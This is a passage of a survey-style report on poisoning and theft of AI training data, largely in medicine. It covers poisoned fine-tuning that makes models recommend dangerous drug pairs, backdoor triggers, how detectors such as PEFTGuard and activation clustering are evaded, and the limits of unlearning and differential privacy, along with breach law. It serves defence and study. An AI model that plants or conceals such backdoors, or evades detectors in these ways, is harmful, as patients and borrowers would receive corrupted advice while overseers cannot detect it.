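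| Recommendation | Original model | After clean fine-tuning | After poisoned fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 vaccine | 88.1% | 99.5% | 20.4% |
| Dangerous drug combination | 1.0% | 0.5% | 60.2% |
| MRI scan | 29.9% | 45.5% | 97.0% |
| CT scan | 64.2% | 75.0% | 92.0% |

On three medical benchmarks, the poisoned models mostly scored within four percentage points of models fine-tuned on clean data. The one larger gap was 6.5 points, for the model trained to prescribe the dangerous drug pair, but that model did almost as well as its clean counterpart on the other two benchmarks. A hospital with no clean version for comparison could therefore buy such a model without noticing anything wrong. The models also gave plausible reasons for their advice, which makes the errors harder for patients to recognise.

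The experiment is a better model of a malicious supplier than of an outsider who slips a few records into a hospital's data, because the attacker chose the fine-tuning examples and the effect grew with the share that was poisoned. A supplier might not need to alter the training data at all. When Yang and colleagues gave the original GPT-4o hidden instructions, it recommended the dangerous combination for 61.2 percent of patients. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* describes another attack, which inserts false medical facts by editing 1.1 percent of a finished model's parameters.

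An unusual recommendation would not prove that someone had tampered with the model. One untouched model, Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, recommended the vaccine for only 8 percent of the same patients. The notes describe people who were in intensive care between 2001 and 2012, so none of them received the advice.

### Harm from exposed health records

A thief who copies health records can harm patients without changing a model. In October 2020, an extortionist threatened to publish therapy notes stolen from Vastaamo, a Finnish psychotherapy company. The breach affected about 33,000 patients. When the company did not pay, the extortionist emailed patients and demanded €200 in bitcoin, or €500 if they missed a deadline. The extortionist also published records online. A Finnish court convicted Aleksanteri Kivimäki of the crimes in 2024 and sentenced him to more than six years in prison.

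Nobody has shown that the notes were AI training data, but similar notes would be useful for training a therapy chatbot, and their theft would expose patients to the same threat. Payment could not guarantee that the criminal would delete every copy. The fear of publication alone could damage the health of someone already in treatment for depression or trauma.

Removing names helps but may not be enough. Fredrikson and colleagues cite research by Latanya Sweeney showing that a few personal details can identify patients in medical records. The UK Biobank listings raised the same concern. Identification can reveal a condition that a person has hidden from an employer or relative, with consequences ranging from embarrassment to violence.

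Fear of exposure can also lead people to avoid care. Someone who worries that a clinic will leak their HIV test result may not take the test, and may therefore start treatment later. Agaku and colleagues estimated from a US survey in 2011 and 2012 that about 12 percent of adults had withheld information from a healthcare provider because of security concerns. The survey does not show how many became sicker as a result. It measured general concern, so it cannot isolate the effect of a particular breach.

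### Did hospital breaches increase deaths?

Choi, Johnson and Lehmann (2019) compared US hospitals before and after data breaches. In the three years after a breach, the share of heart-attack patients who died within 30 days rose by as much as 0.36 percentage points, or 36 extra deaths per 10,000 patients. The time from arrival to an electrocardiogram, a test of the heart's electrical activity, rose by as much as 2.7 minutes.

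The researchers suggested that the hospitals' response to the breach caused the delays. New passwords, extra login steps and unfamiliar software can slow down staff who need a patient's record urgently. If so, a loss of confidentiality could harm even patients whose data was not stolen, because these changes affect everyone the hospital treats.

The finding remains disputed because the study could not assign breaches at random. Hospitals that suffer a breach may also have older computers, more complicated cases or management problems that affect care. Comparing hospitals over time removes differences that stay constant, but not problems that worsen around the time of the breach. The term "breach" also covers very different events, from a lost laptop to a large intrusion. The result does not prove that breaches kill patients, but it is a reason to test security changes carefully before introducing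 them in an emergency department.

### Medical identity theft

Medical identity theft can turn a loss of confidentiality into a loss of integrity. A thief uses someone else's name and insurance details to get treatment, and the hospital adds the thief's diagnoses, allergies and test results to the victim's record. The victim may then be billed for care they never had and, more seriously, a doctor may rely on the false information when treating them.

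For example, if the thief took penicillin safely, the record might say that the patient tolerates it, even though the patient is severely allergic. A model that checks prescriptions could then approve the drug while working as its developer intended. The thief has corrupted the patient's record but has not poisoned the model.

The mixed record could also become training data. One such record would have little effect on a large model, but many could cause it to learn false relationships between diseases and treatments. Mixed records can be difficult to correct because staff must work out which entries belong to which person, and privacy rights may not allow the victim to see the thief's information. An incorrect allergy entry, unlike a false debt, can cause harm before anyone has a chance to dispute it.

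### The record of real attacks

Criminals often attack healthcare organisations, but the published cases mostly concern stolen data and disabled computers. *A Decade of Healthcare Cyber Threats* (Rahi, Siddika and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,214 records of techniques used by 44 hacking groups, malware families and campaigns that targeted healthcare between 2017 and 2024. The largest incident it mentions, the 2024 attack on the US payment company Change Healthcare, affected 192.7 million people and cost $2.4 billion.

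Rahi and colleagues observe that descriptions of threats to clinical AI rest mainly on laboratory demonstrations. They argue that the same attackers could reach AI systems with their usual methods. For example, 12 of the 44 attackers used valid login details, which could let an intruder alter training records if the account had permission. This is a plausible way to poison a model, but it does not show that any of these attackers did so.

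The clearest known harm to patients comes from systems that stop working. In June 2024, ransomware disrupted Synnovis, a company that processes blood tests for London hospitals. King's College Hospital later said that a long wait for a blood test result, caused by the attack, had contributed to a patient's death. This harm came from a loss of availability and did not require the attackers to change any medical data.

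There is no publicly documented case of a patient being injured by deliberate poisoning of training data. Such attacks may be rare, since criminals can make money more easily from ransomware or stolen records. But injuries from poisoning would also be hard to recognise. The blood thinner warfarin is already one of the leading causes of drug-related harm in the United States, according to Fredrikson and colleagues, so one more patient with severe bleeding would not look suspicious. To connect the injury to poisoning, investigators would need the exact model that recommended the dose, the information it had about the patient, and an unpoisoned version of the model for comparison.

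## Detecting, repairing and reporting each kind of loss

A company can often find out that someone copied its training data, but it can't get the copies back. It may never find out that someone poisoned a model, but if it does, it can in principle train a new one. The law also treats the two losses differently in what companies must report and who can claim compensation.

### Signs of copying and signs of change

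Storage services can log which account opened a file, when, and how much it downloaded. A sudden download of a whole dataset stands out in these logs, unless the thief uses valid credentials and behaves like an ordinary user, as the intruders who took Uber's licence records did. The logs cover only the company's own copy, so when a supplier or research partner leaks the data, the first sign may be a listing offering it for sale, as with UK Biobank.

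Copying a dataset doesn't change it, so inspecting it won't show that someone copied it. A developer can detect alteration by comparing the file with an earlier record of it, usually a checksum called a hash. The common SHA-256 method produces 64 characters for a file of any size, and changing one digit of one patient's dose gives a completely different result. The developer calculates the hash after approving the dataset, stores it where an intruder can't edit it, and calculates it again just before training to check that the two match.

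A matching hash proves only that the file has not changed since approval, so false records that were already there will pass. Hashes also work badly for datasets that are lists of web addresses, because resizing a picture changes its hash, and a strict check would discard pictures that a website had only resized.

Provenance records show who supplied each piece of data, when, and what anyone did to it afterwards. Each party can sign its entry with a cryptographic key. If a contractor turns out to be dishonest, the developer can use these records to find and remove everything that contractor supplied. But signatures don't verify that the data is true, so a malicious doctor can sign false warfarin doses and contribute them to a shared dataset.

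### Removing records that do not fit

A developer who can't trust the source of the data can look for records that disagree with the rest. Jagielski and colleagues designed a defence of this kind, called TRIM, for linear regression. It needs to know how many of the N records are false. If that number is p, TRIM works as follows:

1. Pick n = N − p records at random and fit the model to them.
2. Measure the model's error on all N records, and keep the n with the smallest errors.
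3. Fit the model again to those n records, and repeat until the error stops changing.

The delivery company has nine true records of 30 minutes and one false record of 130. Suppose TRIM's first random choice includes the false record and leaves out a true one. The average of the chosen records is then about 41 minutes. The true records are 11 minutes from that average and the false one is 89 minutes from it, so TRIM drops the false one, and the next average is 30.

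In the experiments on patients, loans and house prices, TRIM kept the average squared error within 1 percent of the unpoisoned model's, or below it. Older methods did much worse. In one test on house prices, poisoning multiplied the error by about 60. RANSAC, which fits the model to random samples and rejects records far from the result, reduced it to 4.7 times the clean error. Huber regression's error was more than three times that of the undefended model. Huber regression had held up well against Müller and colleagues' cruder poisoning of warfarin data, but Jagielski and colleagues' false records resemble true ones, so a method that looks for extreme values can miss them.

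TRIM also comes with a mathematical guarantee. Let α = p/n be the number of false records per true one. The best possible solution to TRIM's problem has an average squared error of at most

1 + α/(1 − α)

times the training loss of the clean model, measured on some set of (1 − α)n true records. With one false record for every five true ones, the factor is 1.25. The guarantee has two gaps. TRIM may settle on a solution that isn't the best one, and with α = 0.2 the guarantee leaves out a fifth of the true records, which could include most of the patients with some rare condition.

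A bigger practical problem is that TRIM needs to know p, the number of false records. The researchers gave TRIM this number because they had added the records themselves, but an attacker won't disclose it, so a developer has to guess. If the guess is too low, some false records stay in. If it is too high, TRIM discards true records, starting with those that fit worst, which in medicine often belong to unusual patients.

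TRIM can also fail against a backdoor. In the version of the delivery model with a separate term for a rare depot code, only the false record has that code. Once the training set includes that record, the model fits it perfectly, leaving no error for TRIM to detect.

### Looking for a backdoor

Some detectors therefore examine how a network processes its training examples. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (Tamang, 2026) combines two established methods. Both use activations, the numbers a network calculates in its intermediate layers. The first finds the direction in which the activations of one class vary most, and scores each example by its squared distance from the class average in that direction. The second splits the class into two clusters and flags the smaller one as poison, but only if it makes up at most 35 percent of the class. Without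 this limit, the method would flag part of every clean class, because it always produces two clusters.

Tamang planted backdoors in models by adding a small white square to some training images and changing their labels. A detector combining clustering with a second method was nearly perfect on chest X-rays, with an AUC of at least 0.996. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small photographs in ten classes, it did well when 1 or 5 percent of the images were poisoned but failed at 10 percent. At that level the backdoor worked 97.2 percent of the time, yet clustering flagged no images and the second method's AUC was 0.545, barely better than guessing.

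More poison was harder to find because it made up half of its class. Each class has 5,000 images, and the attack moved another 5,000 into one of them, so neither cluster fell below the 35 percent limit. The equal sizes probably also defeated the first method, because the average of two equal groups lies midway between them and is equally far from both. An attacker who knew about the limit could defeat the clustering method by adding more poison.

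Other detectors run while the model is in use and reject suspicious prompts. How well they work can depend on what the backdoor does. *LoRAScan* (2026) reports that another detector, ConfGuard, caught backdoors that make a model refuse requests but did poorly on those that unlock harmful answers or make the model's tone negative. ConfGuard looks for unusually confident output. Refusals tend to use stock phrases, which a model produces with high confidence, while harmful answers vary much more.

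Attackers can study published detectors and change their methods to evade them. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes how this happened to PEFTGuard, which checks adapters for backdoors. Adapters are small sets of extra parameters that people share online to give a model a new skill. PEFTGuard recognised backdoored adapters by patterns in their parameters, but it stopped working when a later attack blended the parameters so that the patterns no longer stood out. Another detector, BAIT, is harder to evade. In the reported tests, an attacker had to alter a large share of the training examples to evade it, which weakened the attack or reduced the model's normal performance.

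Many detectors have never been tested against an attacker who knows how they work. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) assumes an attacker who does not adapt, and describes robustness to adaptive attackers as an open problem. Microsoft's trigger scanner has the same weakness. A clean result from any of these tools therefore does more to rule out tampering by a careless attacker than by a skilled one.

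### Retraining from clean data

The surest way to repair a poisoned model is to delete the false records and retrain the model from scratch. This takes time, so a hospital would also want an older model to use in the meantime. *Cybersecurity Aspects of Artificial Intelligence* lists reverting to a safe fallback model among the ways to limit damage. If the developer published the poisoned model for download, other people's copies will stay poisoned, just as copies of a stolen dataset stay in circulation.

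Retraining works only if the developer finds enough of the poisoned records. Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025), in *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)*, studied how success depends on the share found and on how similar the false records are to one another. Randomly wrong labels have little in common, so any that remain mostly affect the model's answers on those same examples. Records that share a trigger all train the model to respond to it in the same way, so even a few left in the data can make the new model learn that response again.

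Souly and colleagues' threshold of between 100 and 250 poisoned documents suggests how many a developer can miss before the backdoor might return. If an attacker plants 500 and the developer finds half, the remaining 250 could be enough to bring it back. If the developer finds 90 percent, the remaining 50 probably would not be.

### Machine unlearning

Retraining a large model can cost millions of dollars, so researchers have looked for ways to remove the effect of particular records from an existing model. This is called machine unlearning. Developers also want it so they can honour requests to delete personal data that a model was trained on.

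Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested eight unlearning methods on an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 and a language model with 355 million parameters that classified film reviews. They made the test generous by giving each method a full list of the poisoned examples and a tenth of the computing power used in the original training. No method removed every kind of poison.

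The table gives their results for indiscriminate poisoning of 1,250 of the 50,000 photographs, or 2.5 percent.

| Repair | Accuracy on clean test images |
|---|---|
| None | 69.6% |
| Retraining without the poison | 89.2% |
| More training on the clean images | 86.7% |
| SCRUB (moves the model away from its old answers on the poison and keeps its other answers) | 84.2% |
| More training of the last layers only | 63.8% |
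| Retraining the last layers from scratch | 43.3% |
| Gradient ascent (training in reverse on the poison) | 10.0% |

With ten classes, 10 percent accuracy is no better than guessing, so some of these repairs did more damage than the attack. Continued training on clean images worked nearly as well as full retraining here, but it typically failed against targeted poisoning.

The researchers suggest two reasons. Poison moves a model's parameters further than ordinary examples do, so undoing it takes more steps. It also moves the parameters in a direction that clean examples hardly affect. The researchers confirmed both effects only in simple models, where the best parameters are easy to calculate.

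The delivery model b + c·t illustrates the second reason. The false record has set c, the effect of the depot code, to 100. None of the clean records has the code, so c doesn't affect the model's error on them, and no amount of further training on them will change it. A new model that starts with c = 0 and is trained only on the clean records will keep c at 0.

Pawelczyk and colleagues also found that a common way of checking unlearning can be misleading. Developers often run a membership inference test and conclude that unlearning has worked if the test no longer identifies the deleted records as training data. Most of the methods did well on this test. The team then ran a more sensitive one, in which they added faint random noise to some training images, recorded the noise, trained the model, and used each method to unlearn those images. After every method, the model's gradients still matched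 the recorded noise better than fresh noise, at least for the image classifier. A company that honours a deletion request with one of these methods could therefore believe it has removed a person's data when traces remain.

### Later work on removing poison

A later position paper, *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (2026), accepts the result and argues that poisoning is a particularly informative test because it shows whether a model's behaviour has changed, not just whether it avoids repeating certain text. *MUBox* (2025) reports better results for backdoors in an image classifier. Most of the methods it tested neutralised them when the developer had identified all the poisoned data. Results for wrongly labelled images were less consistent.

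Developers rarely identify all the manipulated data. According to *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026), existing methods for removing its effects get worse quickly when the developer has found less than 80 percent of it. Schoepf and colleagues' own method, REM, tries to address this by adding neurons to the network, steering the effect of the manipulated data into them, and then switching them off. It performed well when the developer had found anywhere from 10 to 100 percent of the manipulated data, but the tests covered only small image classifiers.

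A developer may have no access to the training data, for example after downloading a model. To repair such a model, Mozafari, Wani and colleagues (2025), in *Subtract the Corruption*, briefly train it on a small set of new examples that imitate the suspected poison. This training strengthens the unwanted behaviour. They record how it changes the parameters, then move the parameters in the opposite direction. This nearly eliminated backdoors in their tests, but a defender has to suspect the right kind of poison to imitate it.

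Iwahana and colleagues use a similar idea for language models. They plant a second backdoor with a trigger they know, then train the model to respond safely to that trigger. In their tests this also substantially weakened the attacker's backdoor, probably because different triggers with the same purpose change the network's activations in similar ways. The defender needs to know what the attacker's backdoor is for, such as making the model answer harmful requests, but not what triggers it.

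Another approach is to remove the part of the network that carries the backdoor. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) disabled 0.1 percent of the neurons in six open language models. This cut the attacks' success rates by more than 95 percent, so an attack that had worked 70 percent of the time would work less than 3.5 percent of the time. The models kept about 97 percent of their normal performance.

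A low attack success rate can hide a new problem, though. Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi (2026), in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*, explain that gradient ascent may redirect a trigger instead of disabling it. Suppose a news classifier sees the trigger and gives "sport" a probability of 0.90, "business" 0.07, "world" 0.02 and "science" 0.01. Gradient ascent lowers the score for "sport" and raises the others in proportion to their probabilities, so "business" gets 70 percent of the increase. The trigger may then make the model answer "business", whatever the article is about. The removal would look completely successful in a test that counts only wrong "sport" labels. Chapagain and colleagues instead train the model to give the same answer with and without the trigger. The defender must know or reconstruct the trigger, and the method doesn't guarantee protection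 against other triggers.

Repairs may also reduce accuracy more than published figures suggest. In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) examined BackdoorBench, a widely used test of defences for image models. For three of its sixteen attacks, the training settings never lowered the learning rate, which left the poisoned models less accurate than they should have been. Defences that included further training then raised their accuracy, so removing the backdoor did not seem to reduce it. Xu and colleagues ran eight defences on nearly identical models with at most ten poisoned images, too few to create a backdoor. Seven of the defences reduced accuracy by 0.13 to 5.7 percentage points, and the eighth ruined the model. With a 5.7-point loss, a hospital that applied such a defence to a clean model as a precaution would get 57 more wrong answers in every 1,000.

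### Can differential privacy stop both?

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can influence a model, so it should limit the effect of a poisoned record as well as protect a private one. *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (Ma, Zhu and Hsu, 2019) shows how far this protection goes.

For one changed record, and leaving out the small allowance δ, the probability of any result can grow by a factor of at most e^ε. If an attacker changes k records, we can imagine the changes happening one at a time. Each change multiplies the limit by e^ε again, so the limit for all of them is

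(e^ε)^k = e^(kε)

The table shows how quickly this grows.

| Changed records | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.01 | 1.11 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 1.11 | 2.7 | 22,026 |
| 250 | 12.2 | 72 billion | about 4 × 10^108 |

Suppose that training on clean data has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a model with some dangerous behaviour. With ε = 1, a single poisoned record could raise this to at most 2.7 in a million. For 250 poisoned records, as in Souly and colleagues' experiment, the limit is far above 100 percent, so it provides no guarantee. To keep the factor at 2.7 for 250 records, the developer would need ε = 1/250, or 0.004. Even at this setting, 250 changes multiply the allowance δ by about 430.

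An ε this small requires a lot of noise. The lender publishes the average rate of 10,000 borrowers, whose rates range from 0 to 20 percent, so changing 250 records can move the average by at most 250 × 20/10,000 = 0.5 percentage points. With ε = 0.004, the noise also has an average size of 0.5 points. To hide the influence of 250 false records, the lender has to add an error about as large as the largest one they could cause.

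The limit describes the worst case, and real attacks may do much less damage. Ma and colleagues' attacks fell short of it, which suggests that differential privacy protects against poisoning better than the limit implies. But the attacks succeeded once the attacker could change enough records.

Auditors can use the same formula in reverse to check a developer's privacy claim, an approach that *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2020) develops. Suppose an auditor adds eight poisoned records, and a certain result then appears in 90 percent of training runs, compared with 1 percent without them. Ignoring δ and sampling error, e^(8ε) must be at least 90, so ε must be at least 0.56 and a developer's claim of ε = 0.1 would be wrong.

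For privacy alone, the method is becoming more practical. Google's *VaultGemma* (2025), a language model with 1 billion parameters, was at the time the largest open model trained entirely with differential privacy. Its guarantee limits what the model can reveal about individual data points, but it was not designed to stop an attacker who can supply hundreds of them. To guard against such an attacker, a developer would still need to check where the data came from.

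### Which losses the law requires companies to report

After its breach, Mercor could write to the people whose files the intruder had downloaded. Breach notification laws depend on being able to list the people affected, though they differ in which events they cover.

| Law | What counts as a breach | Who gets a personal notice | Deadline for that notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: GDPR | A security failure that leads to the destruction, loss, alteration or disclosure of personal data, or access to it | People whose data is affected, if the risk is high | Without undue delay |
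| US: HIPAA | Acquiring, accessing, using or disclosing health information in a way that the rules forbid and that compromises it | Patients whose information was involved | At most 60 days after discovery |
| California: Civil Code | Unauthorised acquisition of computer data that compromises the security, confidentiality or integrity of personal information | Residents whose unencrypted information someone acquired | 30 days after discovery, since January 2026 |

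Unlike California's law and HIPAA, the GDPR treats unauthorised alteration as a breach in its own right. California's definition mentions integrity only as something that acquiring data may compromise, so an intruder who altered records without taking any would probably fall outside it. HIPAA doesn't list alteration, although someone who breaks in and edits a patient's record will usually have accessed it too.

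Suppose an intruder changes the doses in real patients' records, and a hospital then trains a dosing model on them. Under the GDPR, the hospital must tell its regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. This duty refers to risks to people in general, so the hospital should arguably consider future patients too. But it has to send personal notices only to the people whose data the intruder changed, not to a new patient who gets a dangerous dose.

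If a malicious contributor adds invented patients instead, this probably isn't a personal data breach under the GDPR, and the two US laws would not cover it either. The same would usually be true of false medical articles planted on the web. None of the three laws would require anyone to warn the people who later receive bad advice.

Other rules could reveal such cases. In the EU, a dosing program can count as a medical device, and a device's manufacturer must report serious incidents to the authorities and warn its customers when it takes corrective action for safety reasons. A hospital that received such a warning could contact its patients. The EU's AI Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities, but not to the people harmed.

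Even a company willing to notify victims might not know whom to contact. It would need a record of every decision and the model version used. The AI Act will require organisations that use high-risk systems to keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months. If a lender discovers poisoning after a year, it may already have deleted the logs of decisions about the first victims.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing the GDPR so that companies would have to tell regulators only about breaches likely to cause a high risk, and would have 96 hours to do so instead of 72. If adopted, the changes could make alterations in training data less visible, because a company that can't yet tell how a model has changed may find it easy to decide that the risk is not high.

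### Models that contain personal data

A stolen model may also expose personal data. In Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024, the European Data Protection Board concluded that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous, so regulators have to judge each case. A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract personal data about the people in its training data, or obtain it through queries, by any means reasonably likely to be used.

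If a model fails this test, its parameters contain personal data, so stealing them could be a personal data breach even if the training records stay safe. A developer would have to consider attacks such as membership inference and model inversion, as well as whether the model repeats its training text.

According to the opinion, if a developer built a model by processing personal data unlawfully, a regulator can order a remedy, which may include retraining or deleting the model. The unlearning experiments suggest that regulators should be cautious if a developer offers unlearning instead.

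### Security duties under the AI Act

*Cybersecurity Aspects of Artificial Intelligence* identifies two main EU security duties for AI. Article 32 of the GDPR requires security that matches the risk of processing personal data, and Article 15 of the AI Act requires an appropriate level of cybersecurity for high-risk systems. The GDPR duty already applies, but it concerns personal data, so a model poisoned with invented records fits more naturally under the AI Act.

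Article 15(5) of the AI Act requires providers, where appropriate, to take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for poisoning of training data, poisoning of pretrained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality. It does not prescribe a method, so a provider could use hashes, detectors, adversarial training or differential privacy, but would have to justify the choice.

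These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 15(5) would cover a poisoned credit-scoring model eight months before a poisoned medical device.

### Compensation for stolen or false data

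In US federal courts, people who sue must show a concrete injury. The Supreme Court applied this rule strictly in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a case about false data. TransUnion, a credit bureau, had marked people's files with warnings that they might be on a government list of terrorists and other criminals. Of the 8,185 class members, the Court let 1,853 seek damages because TransUnion had sent their misleading reports to other companies. The other 6,332 could not, because no third party had received their reports and a risk of future harm was not enough.

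The decision makes it harder for people in a breach to sue before anyone misuses their data, but lower courts still allow some of these suits. In *Clemens v. ExecuPharm* (2022), a federal appeals court let a former employee sue after a criminal group published her stolen records on the dark web, because this made the danger of misuse imminent. In California, consumers can also claim roughly $100 to $800 each, without proving a financial loss, if a company's poor security leads to the theft of certain unencrypted personal information.

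Someone who got a more expensive loan because the lender's model was poisoned would have a concrete injury, the extra interest. This would be hard to prove, because only the lender is likely to have evidence of the terms a clean model would have produced.

People who fear misuse of their data can get compensation more easily under EU law. In 2019 hackers published data on millions of people that they had stolen from Bulgaria's tax agency. In the resulting case, *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that fear of future misuse can by itself count as damage under the GDPR. The person must prove the fear, and the national court must check that it is well founded. In *MediaMarktSaturn* (2024), a shop had given a customer's papers to the wrong person but got them back within about half an hour. The Court of Justice held that a purely hypothetical risk of misuse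 was not enough for compensation if nobody had read the papers.

This approach eases one of the main problems for victims of data theft, who can rarely trace a fraud to one breach. If they claim for fear instead, they only have to link the fear to the breach. The approach helps victims of poisoning much less, because people can't fear an alteration they don't know about. A borrower could still argue that the lender broke the GDPR by running their application through an insecure or inaccurate system. The borrower's data wouldn't have to be in the training data, but no leading case has tested this argument on a poisoned model.

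New EU product liability rules will help some victims of poisoning. They are due to apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and they treat software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the injured person shows that the defect or link is likely. The manufacturer remains liable even if a hacker's actions contributed to the harm.

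A patient who bled after taking a dose from a poisoned program could use these rules, whether or not the patient's records were in the training data. The borrower could not, because the rules cover death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage and data loss, but not purely financial losses. The Commission proposed a separate law to make it easier to sue over harm from AI in general, but withdrew the proposal in 2025.

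The manufacturer could also have a defence, because in most cases it is not liable if the state of scientific knowledge made it impossible to discover the defect when it sold the product or while it still controlled it. If a backdoor was well hidden, the manufacturer could point to the weaknesses of current detectors. The patient could reply that the manufacturer never checked where its data came from. A court might then have to decide whether better records would have revealed the poison, even though no test of the finished model could.
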